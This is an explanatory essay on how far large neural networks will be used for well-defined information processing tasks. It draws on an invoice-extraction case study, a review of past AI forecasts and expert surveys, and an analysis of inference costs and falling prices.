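# How far large neural networks will be applied across well-defined information processing tasks

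## The question and the terms it depends on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples rather than from instructions a person wrote. Engineers have built steadily larger networks since the early 2010s, and people now use them to translate text, forecast the weather, read medical scans and write software. The forecasting question is how many of the information processing tasks that someone can define clearly will have a large neural network as the method people use. An information processing task takes in information and produces information, such as turning a scanned form into a row in a database, so physical work like laying bricks doesn't count.

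The answer depends on what "well-defined" and "applied" mean. A well-defined task could be anything from sorting a list to judging a legal memo, and "applied" could mean anything from a laboratory demonstration to daily use in a company. People who agree on every fact about a task can still give opposite answers if they define these terms differently.

### Neural networks, large and small

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, a unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more learned number. The result goes to units in the next layer. Programmers do not write in the patterns that the layers detect. The *International AI Safety Report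 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network for images, in which early layers pick up edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

Training sets the weights. Software feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference follows training. A user supplies a new input, and the network computes an output with its weights fixed. Developers pay for a training run once, but inference costs money each time the network processes a document or scan.

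There is no agreed size at which a network becomes large. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do*, wrote of large networks with up to hundreds of millions of weights. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, treated a model with 24 billion weights as the small, economical option. A workable range for "large" is millions to trillions of weights. The lower bound is deliberately low because a network built only to forecast weather or find tumours can be far smaller than a chatbot and still be the best tool for its job.

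A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions. Because people can put so many tasks into words, the same model can summarise a contract or read an invoice, depending on the request. A network trained to output the probability of cancer from skin images can't be given a new task this way. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, such as "open this file" or "run this search", the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The model can therefore take many steps towards a goal and attempt jobs that a single answer couldn't complete.

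### What makes a task well defined

A task is well defined if someone can state its inputs, its required output and its test of success before the work begins. In their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon (2006, in a reprint) called a problem well defined if it was possible to test a proposed answer mechanically. Five years later Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked only for "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". A panel of lawyers working through a checklist is systematic without being mechanical, and a good deal of office work likewise meets the second definition but not the first.

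Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote that using machine learning also requires specifying the task, the measure of performance and the training experience, which is usually a set of inputs paired with correct outputs. A task can be clear to the person doing it even when no such data exists.

It helps to separate three grades of definition, because networks face a different contest in each.

Some tasks, such as sorting a list alphabetically, are specified exactly and require no judgement. A few lines of ordinary code will sort a million names without a mistake. A neural network can at best match that accuracy, and it needs more computation to do so. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, and learned software what they can verify. Learned judgement is still useful for tasks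 that have exact rules but too many possibilities to search completely. Chess has precise rules, but Minsky put the number of move choices in a complete search of the game at about 10¹²⁰, so any practical player, human or machine, has to judge which moves to consider. Exact rules also let a computer simulate games and label the results, which is how, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell pointed out, developers could collect millions of training examples for chess and Go.

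Other tasks come with a record of correct outcomes. Nobody can write down a complete rule for whether it will rain tomorrow, but anyone can score a year of forecasts against the weather that followed. No forecaster is always right, so the natural test is whether one is more accurate than another. The quality of the record matters a great deal. A network trained on doctors' readings of skin images may inherit those doctors' limits. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted that training on the results of later biopsies had produced programs more accurate than human doctors, because a biopsy shows whether the patient actually had cancer.

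The loosest grade relies on an expert's marking scheme. For example, qualified people have to judge whether a summary of a contract is adequate, because no formula or later event will settle it. Their criteria may be written down as a list, perhaps requiring that the summary name the parties, give the termination date and invent no clauses. Two markers can still disagree, and a summary can meet every criterion and still mislead the client. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell named psychiatric diagnosis, hiring decisions and legal cases as fields where correct answers to train on are hard to obtain. Any claim that a network does such work at expert level depends on the marking scheme as much as on the network. Most of these tasks would not count as well defined under the Dartmouth wording, so a forecast based on that wording would cover far fewer tasks.

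### Clear tests can be expensive

A task can have a clear test that is slow or expensive to run. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how long tasks take to do with how long they take to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. For other tasks, checking takes longer than doing. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The diet question is well defined, since researchers could fix the measurements in advance, but the trial would be slow and expensive.

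Sometimes people can do much of the work of checking in advance. An answer key makes every later exam quick to mark, and a thorough set of automatic tests makes a program quick to check, as Wei noted. This effort is worthwhile when the same test will be used on thousands of attempts, and much less so for a contract that a firm will summarise once.

Networks are limited in both training and daily use when their outputs are hard to check. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy argued that whether a task can be verified is now the best predictor of whether a network can learn to do it well, because the network has to practise by starting over, making many attempts efficiently and receiving a score for each. In daily use, even a very good network saves no time if a person must check every output and checking takes as long as doing the work.

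### Five readings of one forecast

Suppose someone predicts that neural networks will be applied to reading the totals on invoices. The prediction could mean any of these:

1. A network can do the task at all.
2. A network does it at expert level, as well as a qualified person under the same test.
3. A network does it reliably, including on repeated attempts and on unusual documents.
4. A network does it more cheaply than the alternative, once the cost of checking and correcting is in the bill.
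5. People are in fact using networks to do it.

Reading invoices is a routine task that tests these distinctions well. When a supplier sends an invoice, someone has to enter the total, date, tax and invoice number into an accounting system, and the correct values are printed on the page.

Neural networks can extract values from bills. Gómez and Sánchez gave 2,400 Spanish electricity bills to two language models that they had not trained for the task. They measured precision, the share of returned values that were right, and recall, the share of values on the page that the model found, and combined the two into an F1 score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 78% with instructions alone. When the request also contained three worked examples, it scored 97.6% on bills whose layouts differed from those in the examples. Both models had trouble with fields such as website addresses, phone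 numbers and energy rates, but not with the total.

It is harder to say whether a network reads invoices at expert level, because the comparison with people is missing. Gómez and Sánchez did not have a clerk read the same bills, and clerks make mistakes too, so 97.6% could be better or worse than a person would manage. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) compared two extraction methods on 102 invoices that people had annotated by hand. It treated those annotations as the correct answers, so it did not measure human accuracy. The ride-hailing firm Uber had a related problem when it tested its own system, described in *Advancing Invoice Document Processing at Uber using GenAI* (2025). It took the invoice data already entered in its systems as correct, so a network that reads a total properly is marked wrong if the earlier entry was wrong.

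Reliability also depends on where the errors fall, which an average doesn't show. An older learning method that Gómez and Sánchez used for comparison had a precision of 91.9% on bill layouts it had seen in training and 67.2% on a layout it had not. The language models did far better on layouts unlike their examples, at 95.2% for Gemini and 91.5% for the smaller model. That is strong evidence that language models can handle new formats, though the bills were synthetic and clean. Uber receives invoices in more than 25 languages, some of them handwritten or scanned, and reported 90% accuracy overall. About a third of its invoices reached 99.5%. On most of the others, a reviewer would probably find something to correct, though not necessarily the total. Uber's engineers were using GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better, but it would need to be much more accurate before an accounts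 department stopped checking the results.

On an invoice, the net amount plus the tax should equal the total. Software can check this with very little computation and without knowing the right answer, and Yashwant and colleagues include failed consistency checks among their measures of extraction quality. When the check fails, a clerk knows which invoice to open. Passing the check is weaker evidence, since a network can copy three consistent figures from the wrong part of the page.

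Whether a network is cheaper depends on what it replaces. Uber reported savings of 25 to 30% compared with its manual process, although the average time spent handling an invoice fell by 70%. The company does not break the figures down, but the gap suggests that a large part of the cost is not clerks' time on each invoice. Where a supplier sends its figures as structured data, ordinary software can load them without a network. The cost also depends on how engineers set up the network. Gómez and Sánchez tried asking for one field at a time, which took 83 requests per invoice, and Gemini scored lower than it did with a single request containing three examples.

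How a task is defined can even affect which network is chosen for it. Uber also tried an open model fine-tuned on its own past invoices. That model was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 on the header fields, which describe the invoice as a whole and presumably include the total. Uber chose GPT-4 because it was better at the individual lines of goods and services. If the task had been only to read totals, Uber might have chosen the open model.

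Uber uses networks for this task, though that is little evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere. The company deployed its system at 90% accuracy because a person checks the extracted figures against the original document before the invoice goes forward for approval and payment. Its engineers plan to remove that check only for kinds of invoice where past accuracy has been 100%. In April 2025, a forecaster could therefore have claimed success if the prediction was that networks would be in use for this task, but not if it was that they would be reliable enough to work unchecked.

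## Predictions about how far neural networks would reach

Far more published predictions about neural networks concern what the networks will be able to do than what people will use them for. The main predictions since 2015 come from an argument based on the speed of the brain, a list on an internet forum, an essay about the future of programming and several large surveys. Enough time has passed to check some of them.

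### What a brain can do in a tenth of a second

Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever argued that large networks were almost bound to succeed at perception. Brain cells are slow, yet people recognise things in a fraction of a second, so recognition can't take many steps. He said the idea was an old one that he had seen in a paper from the early 1980s. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, a set of slides for a Toronto machine learning course that they credited to Sutskever, put numbers on it:

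1. A neuron fires at most 100 times a second.
2. A person can do a simple perceptual task in 0.1 seconds.
3. So the neurons involved can fire at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 times in sequence.
4. One layer of an artificial network can do the work of one such step.
5. So a big ten-layer network can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

The two starting figures are rough, but the conclusion holds even if they are well off. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, and recognition often takes longer than 0.1 seconds. At 300 firings a second for 0.2 seconds, the limit is 60 steps instead of ten. That is still far fewer than the billions of instructions ordinary software can run in sequence every second, and engineers can build networks 60 steps deep. Sutskever mentioned "10 or 15 layers" to Beyer, and said the best vision networks of 2015 already had about 25 steps.

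Step 4 is weaker. A brain cell may do something more complicated than adding up weighted inputs, in which case imitating one firing could take several layers. The brain also runs a vast number of cells at once, and the argument limits only the number of steps, not the number of units each step needs. Since "big" sets no limit on size, a ten-layer network with a trillion units in each layer would satisfy the conclusion, though nobody in 2015 could have run it.

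Even if every step holds, it follows only that some setting of the weights would do the task. Training still has to find that setting. Sutskever made this distinction in a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, where he said that no theorem guaranteed that training would work and that its success was an empirical fact.

In the early 2000s, researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers, and their attempts produced nothing sensible. Sutskever attributed this to the small random weights they started with. Each layer multiplies the signal passing through it by its weights. If each layer halves the signal, about a thousandth is left after ten layers (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), and the output hardly depends on the input. Training improves whatever relationship between input and output already exists, so it had almost nothing to work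 with. Larger starting weights, chosen to keep the signal the same size, solved the problem. The conclusion may well have been true for years before it was of practical use.

The prediction came true for perception. Sutskever told Beyer that the argument had motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky, whose large image network did far better than any earlier system. But very little professional work can be done in a tenth of a second. A lawyer who spends an hour on a contract has time for 360,000 firings in sequence. The argument gives no reason to think that one pass through a network could replace them, though it doesn't rule out networks doing such work in some other way. Sutskever expected further gains from models that could compute for more steps, and language models now do this. Each token they write takes another pass through all the layers, with the earlier tokens as input, so a model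 that writes out its reasoning gets many more steps than it has layers.

### A ten-year list from February 2015

A few months before that interview, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong posted *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, a list of predictions for the next five to ten years. Other users replied with their own predictions, some of them directly opposed. The ten-year period ended in February 2025.

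The author expected speech recognition to be essentially solved, even with strong accents, background noise and many languages. In the comments, the author put the odds at 80% that it would be just below the level of a trained stenographer, 30% that it would be somewhat above that level in many languages, and 98% that a phone would no longer make people repeat a request for directions three times. By early 2025, phones transcribed the major languages well but still struggled when several people talked at once and with languages that have little training data. The 80% forecast probably came true, and the 30% one probably didn't.

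The list was about right on translation. The author predicted very good results across a wide variety of languages, though not good enough for most diplomatic business. The predictions for the rest of language processing were much too cautious. The author expected gains of several percentage points on each standard benchmark, but nothing resembling a solution to the hardest parts of language understanding. Language models have since made many of those benchmarks obsolete. One of the author's more ambitious examples, a search for papers critical of a particular earlier paper, is now an ordinary request.

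Assistants such as Siri were predicted to become much more accurate and to let people phrase requests naturally. A commenter predicted instead that they would "continue to be annoying and not very useful", and looked right for most of the decade. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 people could ask an assistant about a rash in their own words, which was another of the list's examples. The improvement came from systems trained to predict text rather than to match a sentence to one of a fixed set of commands.

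**Computer vision** caused the longest dispute. The author predicted tremendous advances. The same sceptical commenter expected many papers but no big commercial success that depended on real scientific progress, because products would avoid the difficulty by controlling conditions such as lighting and camera position. A later reader remarked that this prediction hadn't aged well, which seems fair, since people now search their own untidy photo collections by typing what they want to see. An enthusiast in the same thread was also wrong to claim that computers would "mop up humans on all vision tasks" within a few years.

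The enthusiast's evidence was ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. A new network had an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised hard. Another commenter pointed out that about two thirds of the human's errors came from causes such as difficulty telling dog breeds apart, not knowing the contest's 1,000 labels, or having seen too few examples. The computers made errors of perception, missing objects that were small, partly hidden or at an odd angle. The commenter, who had spent years on computer input devices, added that something can work 99% of the time and be almost unusable because of the last 1%. People often forgot this in the years that followed. In 2016, for example, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

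**Robotics** developed as the sceptics expected. The author predicted rapid advances, including driverless cars, though perhaps not everywhere. The sceptical commenter predicted that there would be no robot butlers or maids within ten years, and that robots would work only in controlled surroundings. There were no robot butlers in 2025. Driverless cars carried paying passengers, but made only 0.27% of US rideshare trips in the last quarter of 2024.

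In the comments, the author also said that computers would probably beat the best people at Go. One reader called this a sucker bet, and another thought progress had plateaued far below world champion level. Thirteen months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

### Karpathy's test, and some rules of thumb

Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) made a more general claim. He called ordinary programming Software 1.0 and the training of neural networks Software 2.0. In Software 2.0, the dataset serves as the source code, and programmers mostly collect and clean examples.

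Karpathy predicted that this method would spread wherever "repeated evaluation is possible and cheap" and the program is hard to write by hand. Sorting a list doesn't qualify, because it is easy to program by hand. He thought a large share of real problems met both conditions, and said the change was under way in image recognition, speech recognition and synthesis, translation, and Go. Neural networks now dominate all of these. He expected the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft to follow, and by 2019 networks were beating top professionals at both, though with some restrictions. More cautiously, he also cited a learned replacement for part of a database as an early hint.

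One drawback, he wrote, was that in many areas people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate model they didn't. Networks could also fail silently, for example by absorbing a bias from their training data.

Karpathy described weights replacing code, but he didn't describe networks writing Software 1.0. Language models have since become very good at writing ordinary code, which then runs without a network. Guerzhoy and Zhang's course slides listed Python as powerful but not learnable, on the grounds that no learning algorithm could take inputs and outputs and produce Python code to match. Language models now do that routinely. This makes the forecasting question harder to score, because a model can write a sorting routine once and a company can then run it a billion times without using a network to sort anything.

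By 2020 there were enough successes for people to reason from precedent. One practitioner, who was often asked by customers whether a problem was feasible, worked from four rules, the most confident first:

1. A network can almost certainly solve a problem that another machine learning method has solved, if the network is allowed to be much larger.
2. It can almost certainly solve a problem very similar to one that networks have already solved.
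3. It can probably solve a problem that people solve from small inputs with little background knowledge, such as telling apart two kinds of tiny black-and-white image.
4. It might solve a problem that people can't, if the inputs are fairly small, contain all the relevant context and determine the answer.

The example for the last rule was predicting the shape a protein folds into, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely achieved at the end of 2020. The rule about similar problems works if someone retrains the network on data from the new problem. Without retraining, a small change can make performance much worse, as an unfamiliar bill layout did for Gómez and Sánchez's older method. The third rule turned out to be too narrow, because a language model picks up a great deal of background knowledge from its training text and can attempt tasks that need more than a little context, such as summarising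 a contract.

Karpathy's test has held up better than the rules. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026, but only for software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need much original thinking. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizon measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs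 useful.

### A survey of 2,778 researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those they reached. Each person saw four of 39 tasks and gave three estimates per task, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

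A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. This is the weakest reading of "applied", since nobody has to build the system or use it. The respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Some of the tasks, like folding laundry and wiring a house, are physical. Many of the others are well-defined information processing, including phone banking, transcribing speech in a noisy room, and answering easily searchable questions better than an expert.

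The combined forecast gave at least even odds that AI could do each of two tasks by 2028 with no human help beyond the instructions: build a payment processing website from scratch, and download a language model and fine-tune it to improve its score on a chosen measure. Coding agents can almost certainly do both now, about two years ahead of that date. Language models could already write good school history essays and simple Python programs when the survey went out. Grace and colleagues had kept every task from their 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it.

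The respondents poorly predicted the order in which AI would reach milestones. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a famous open problem. AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than that. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra revisited her January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year she had decided the prediction was wrong, though on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems that Grace and colleagues gave as examples. Whether the proof meets their milestone depends on how much people contributed, because the milestone allows no further human input.

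An earlier check by Levermore (2023) was more favorable to the experts. Levermore judged which milestones from the 2016 survey had become feasible and found that the experts were broadly right about which areas would advance fastest, although text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. The 2015 forum list had made much the same errors about language and robots. A reader who commented on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a forum copy of Levermore's work, suspected that the 2016 group had just been lucky, noting that the 2022 survey put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT met within months.

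The survey's own results are stronger evidence against relying on the exact dates. Grace and colleagues asked when machines working unaided would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked half the respondents for the years at which fixed probabilities would be reached, and the other half for the probabilities by fixed years. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second.

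A different change of wording had an even larger effect:

| What machines would do better and more cheaply | Even odds, 2022 survey | Even odds, 2023 survey | 10% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of parts of a job that the word "task" does not bring to mind. Before answering it, respondents also named an occupation they thought likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work.

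The forecast also shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which is a lot for a prediction about the 2040s. It's better to read these numbers as a record of what researchers believed just after ChatGPT's release than as a schedule.

### The monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by asking the same people questions with checkable answers over time. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025. Its members include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the US public. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them finished in the top 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament about geopolitics.

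One of the panel's early questions was unusual because it was about how much AI would be used. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public's median was 10%. Both forecasts are for work that AI assists with, which is much less than doing the task itself.

In the same early rounds, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less. The Riemann proof came just over a year later.

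The panel's forecasts of time horizons look similarly cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the round was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

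The longer-range answers imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds of an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. According to Newsroom America, METR's earlier results showed a doubling every four months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached eight hours in late October 2026, and at one doubling every seven months it would do so in early 2027. Trends can slow, but anyone who predicts 2030 needs a reason to expect this one to slow soon.

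Individual forecasters who followed the trend more closely were also too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that she had predicted in January that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by December. Within weeks, METR estimated it at around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous model. She warned against taking the estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

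A bigger doubt is whether these horizons describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If that comparison is roughly right, the panel's forecasts could be too cautious for METR's tasks without being too cautious for office work.

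#### The panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people apply to systems of widely varying ability. Under the institute's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

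A system fails this test if there is a single occupation it cannot handle, so networks could be the best tool for the large majority of well-defined tasks for years before any system passed. But the cost limit is lenient, because a system that costs four times as much as a person could qualify, even though few employers would buy it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's 50% date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by the 80% chance gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. That is later than 2050, which people often quote as the experts' even-odds date for AGI, because the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't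 happen this century. The combined estimate is rough, since it uses medians from separate questions.

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The panel's early rounds did not show people in the industry to be more optimistic than economists. Only 32 of 408 differences between groups of experts were statistically significant, hardly more than chance would produce. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed they usually expected less progress, but by the spring of 2026 they expected eight-hour tasks and AGI sooner than the experts did.

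Some of the panel's other numbers need caution. One question offered three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw* objected that the question had no "none of these" option, so people who expected less progress than the slow scenario could not say so. Readers also found an error in how the institute had presented the answers, and the institute revised both the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

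### Why economists expect so little to change

The clearest disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It again used three scenarios. In the moderate one, AI in 2030 can finish coding tasks that take a person five days and run semi-autonomous research laboratories. In the rapid one, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive.

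Economists and AI experts made nearly the same forecast about capability, giving 61% and 62% chances respectively that 2030 would look most like one of those two scenarios. But the economists still expected growth and employment to stay near their historical trends, with the US economy growing by about 2.5% a year to 2050. Even under the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance, their median growth forecast was only 3.5%. They were very unsure of that number, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

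Their main reason was that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so after people began to use them widely, because businesses had to reorganise around them. Some economists expected human labour to remain the bottleneck in parts of the economy, so faster work elsewhere would have to wait for it. Others pointed to power plants and data centres, which take years to build, or to an ageing population and trade wars, which would offset some of the gains regardless of what AI can do.

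The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to make scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of this. They could be right, but new technology would have to spread through the economy far faster than electricity or computers did. Someone who finds that implausible can accept all of the study's capability forecasts and still expect most offices in 2030 to work much as they do now.

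## What it costs to run a large network

Whether a network is worth using for a task depends partly on what it costs to run. For every token, a chip has to fetch the network's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. Fetching the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and much of the engineering that has made networks cheaper to run addresses this delay.

### From one token to a price list

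Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the network uses. A network with 20 billion weights therefore needs about 40 billion operations per token. Comparing the new token with earlier ones takes some extra work, which grows with the length of the text. A good data-centre chip from 2023 can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second, so it could produce about 25,000 tokens a second with this network if arithmetic were the only limit.

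When a chip serves a single user, it generates tokens far more slowly than its arithmetic speed would allow, because it has to read all the network's weights from memory for each token. For 20 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 40 billion bytes. If the chip can read 4 trillion bytes a second, the reading takes 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most 100 tokens a second, and the part of the chip that does the arithmetic is idle more than 99% of the time.

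Serving many users at once lowers the cost per token. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to tokens from 250 users in about the time it would otherwise spend waiting for the next one. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens cost $8.33 with one user at a time and about 3 cents with 250.

Real services save less than this. The chip has to store and re-read intermediate results for each user's text, and users can't share those, so long documents reduce the number of people it can serve together. The full saving also requires 250 people to have requests at the same moment. A small firm that runs its own network for a few requests a minute pays for a chip that is idle most of the time, which is a good reason to buy tokens from a large provider instead.

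A network has all the tokens of a question from the start, so it can process them together, but it has to write the answer one token at a time. This is a large part of why output costs more than input. According to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026), OpenAI's October prices for GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model, were $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $4 and $20 for the more capable Claude Opus 5.5.

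### Ways to make a token cheaper

The simplest way to save memory and time is to store the weights less precisely. With half a byte per weight instead of two bytes, the 20-billion-weight network takes up 10 billion bytes, and the chip can read it in 2.5 milliseconds instead of 10. But half a byte can represent only 16 values, so engineers have to round each weight, and if they round too coarsely, the network makes more mistakes.

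Another option is distillation. Developers have a large network produce worked answers, then train a smaller one to imitate them. The small network can perform nearly as well as the large one on the kinds of task in its training set. The research institute Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), cautioned that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A company that picks a small model by its test scores may therefore find that it performs worse in use than those scores suggested.

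Developers can also build a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts network, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small learned component picks a few of them for each token. A network with 400 billion weights might use 20 billion per token, so it needs only as much arithmetic as the smaller network above. But the provider still has to hold all 400 billion weights in memory, and when many users share the chips, their tokens use different experts, so the chips end up reading most of the network.

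*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary networks on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, using models whose weights anyone can download. Mixture-of-experts models were usually the cheapest way to get a good score. Ordinary networks were cheaper for poor scores, and none got its error rate much below 40%. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of the gap.

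### How fast prices have fallen

In early 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance was falling. It tracked the cheapest model that could reach each of several scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, scored higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted trend showed the price of matching GPT-4's score on that benchmark falling 40-fold per year. Across all the scores and benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

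Those figures were prices per token and left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the cost of running an entire benchmark, including that reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

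The newest estimate, from Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is a little higher, with costs falling 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

The cost of a capability falls more slowly as the capability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first companies to reach a level can charge a premium until others catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Networks have been able to read clean invoices for years, so the cost of doing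 so will probably fall slowly from here, but it is already low.

Businesses that stick with one class of model see much smaller price reductions. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halves about every 13 months and the price of mid-range models about every 19. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated that quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, across 496 models rather than just the cheapest at each score. To get a 13-fold saving, a company has to keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough for its work, and repeat its tests each time.

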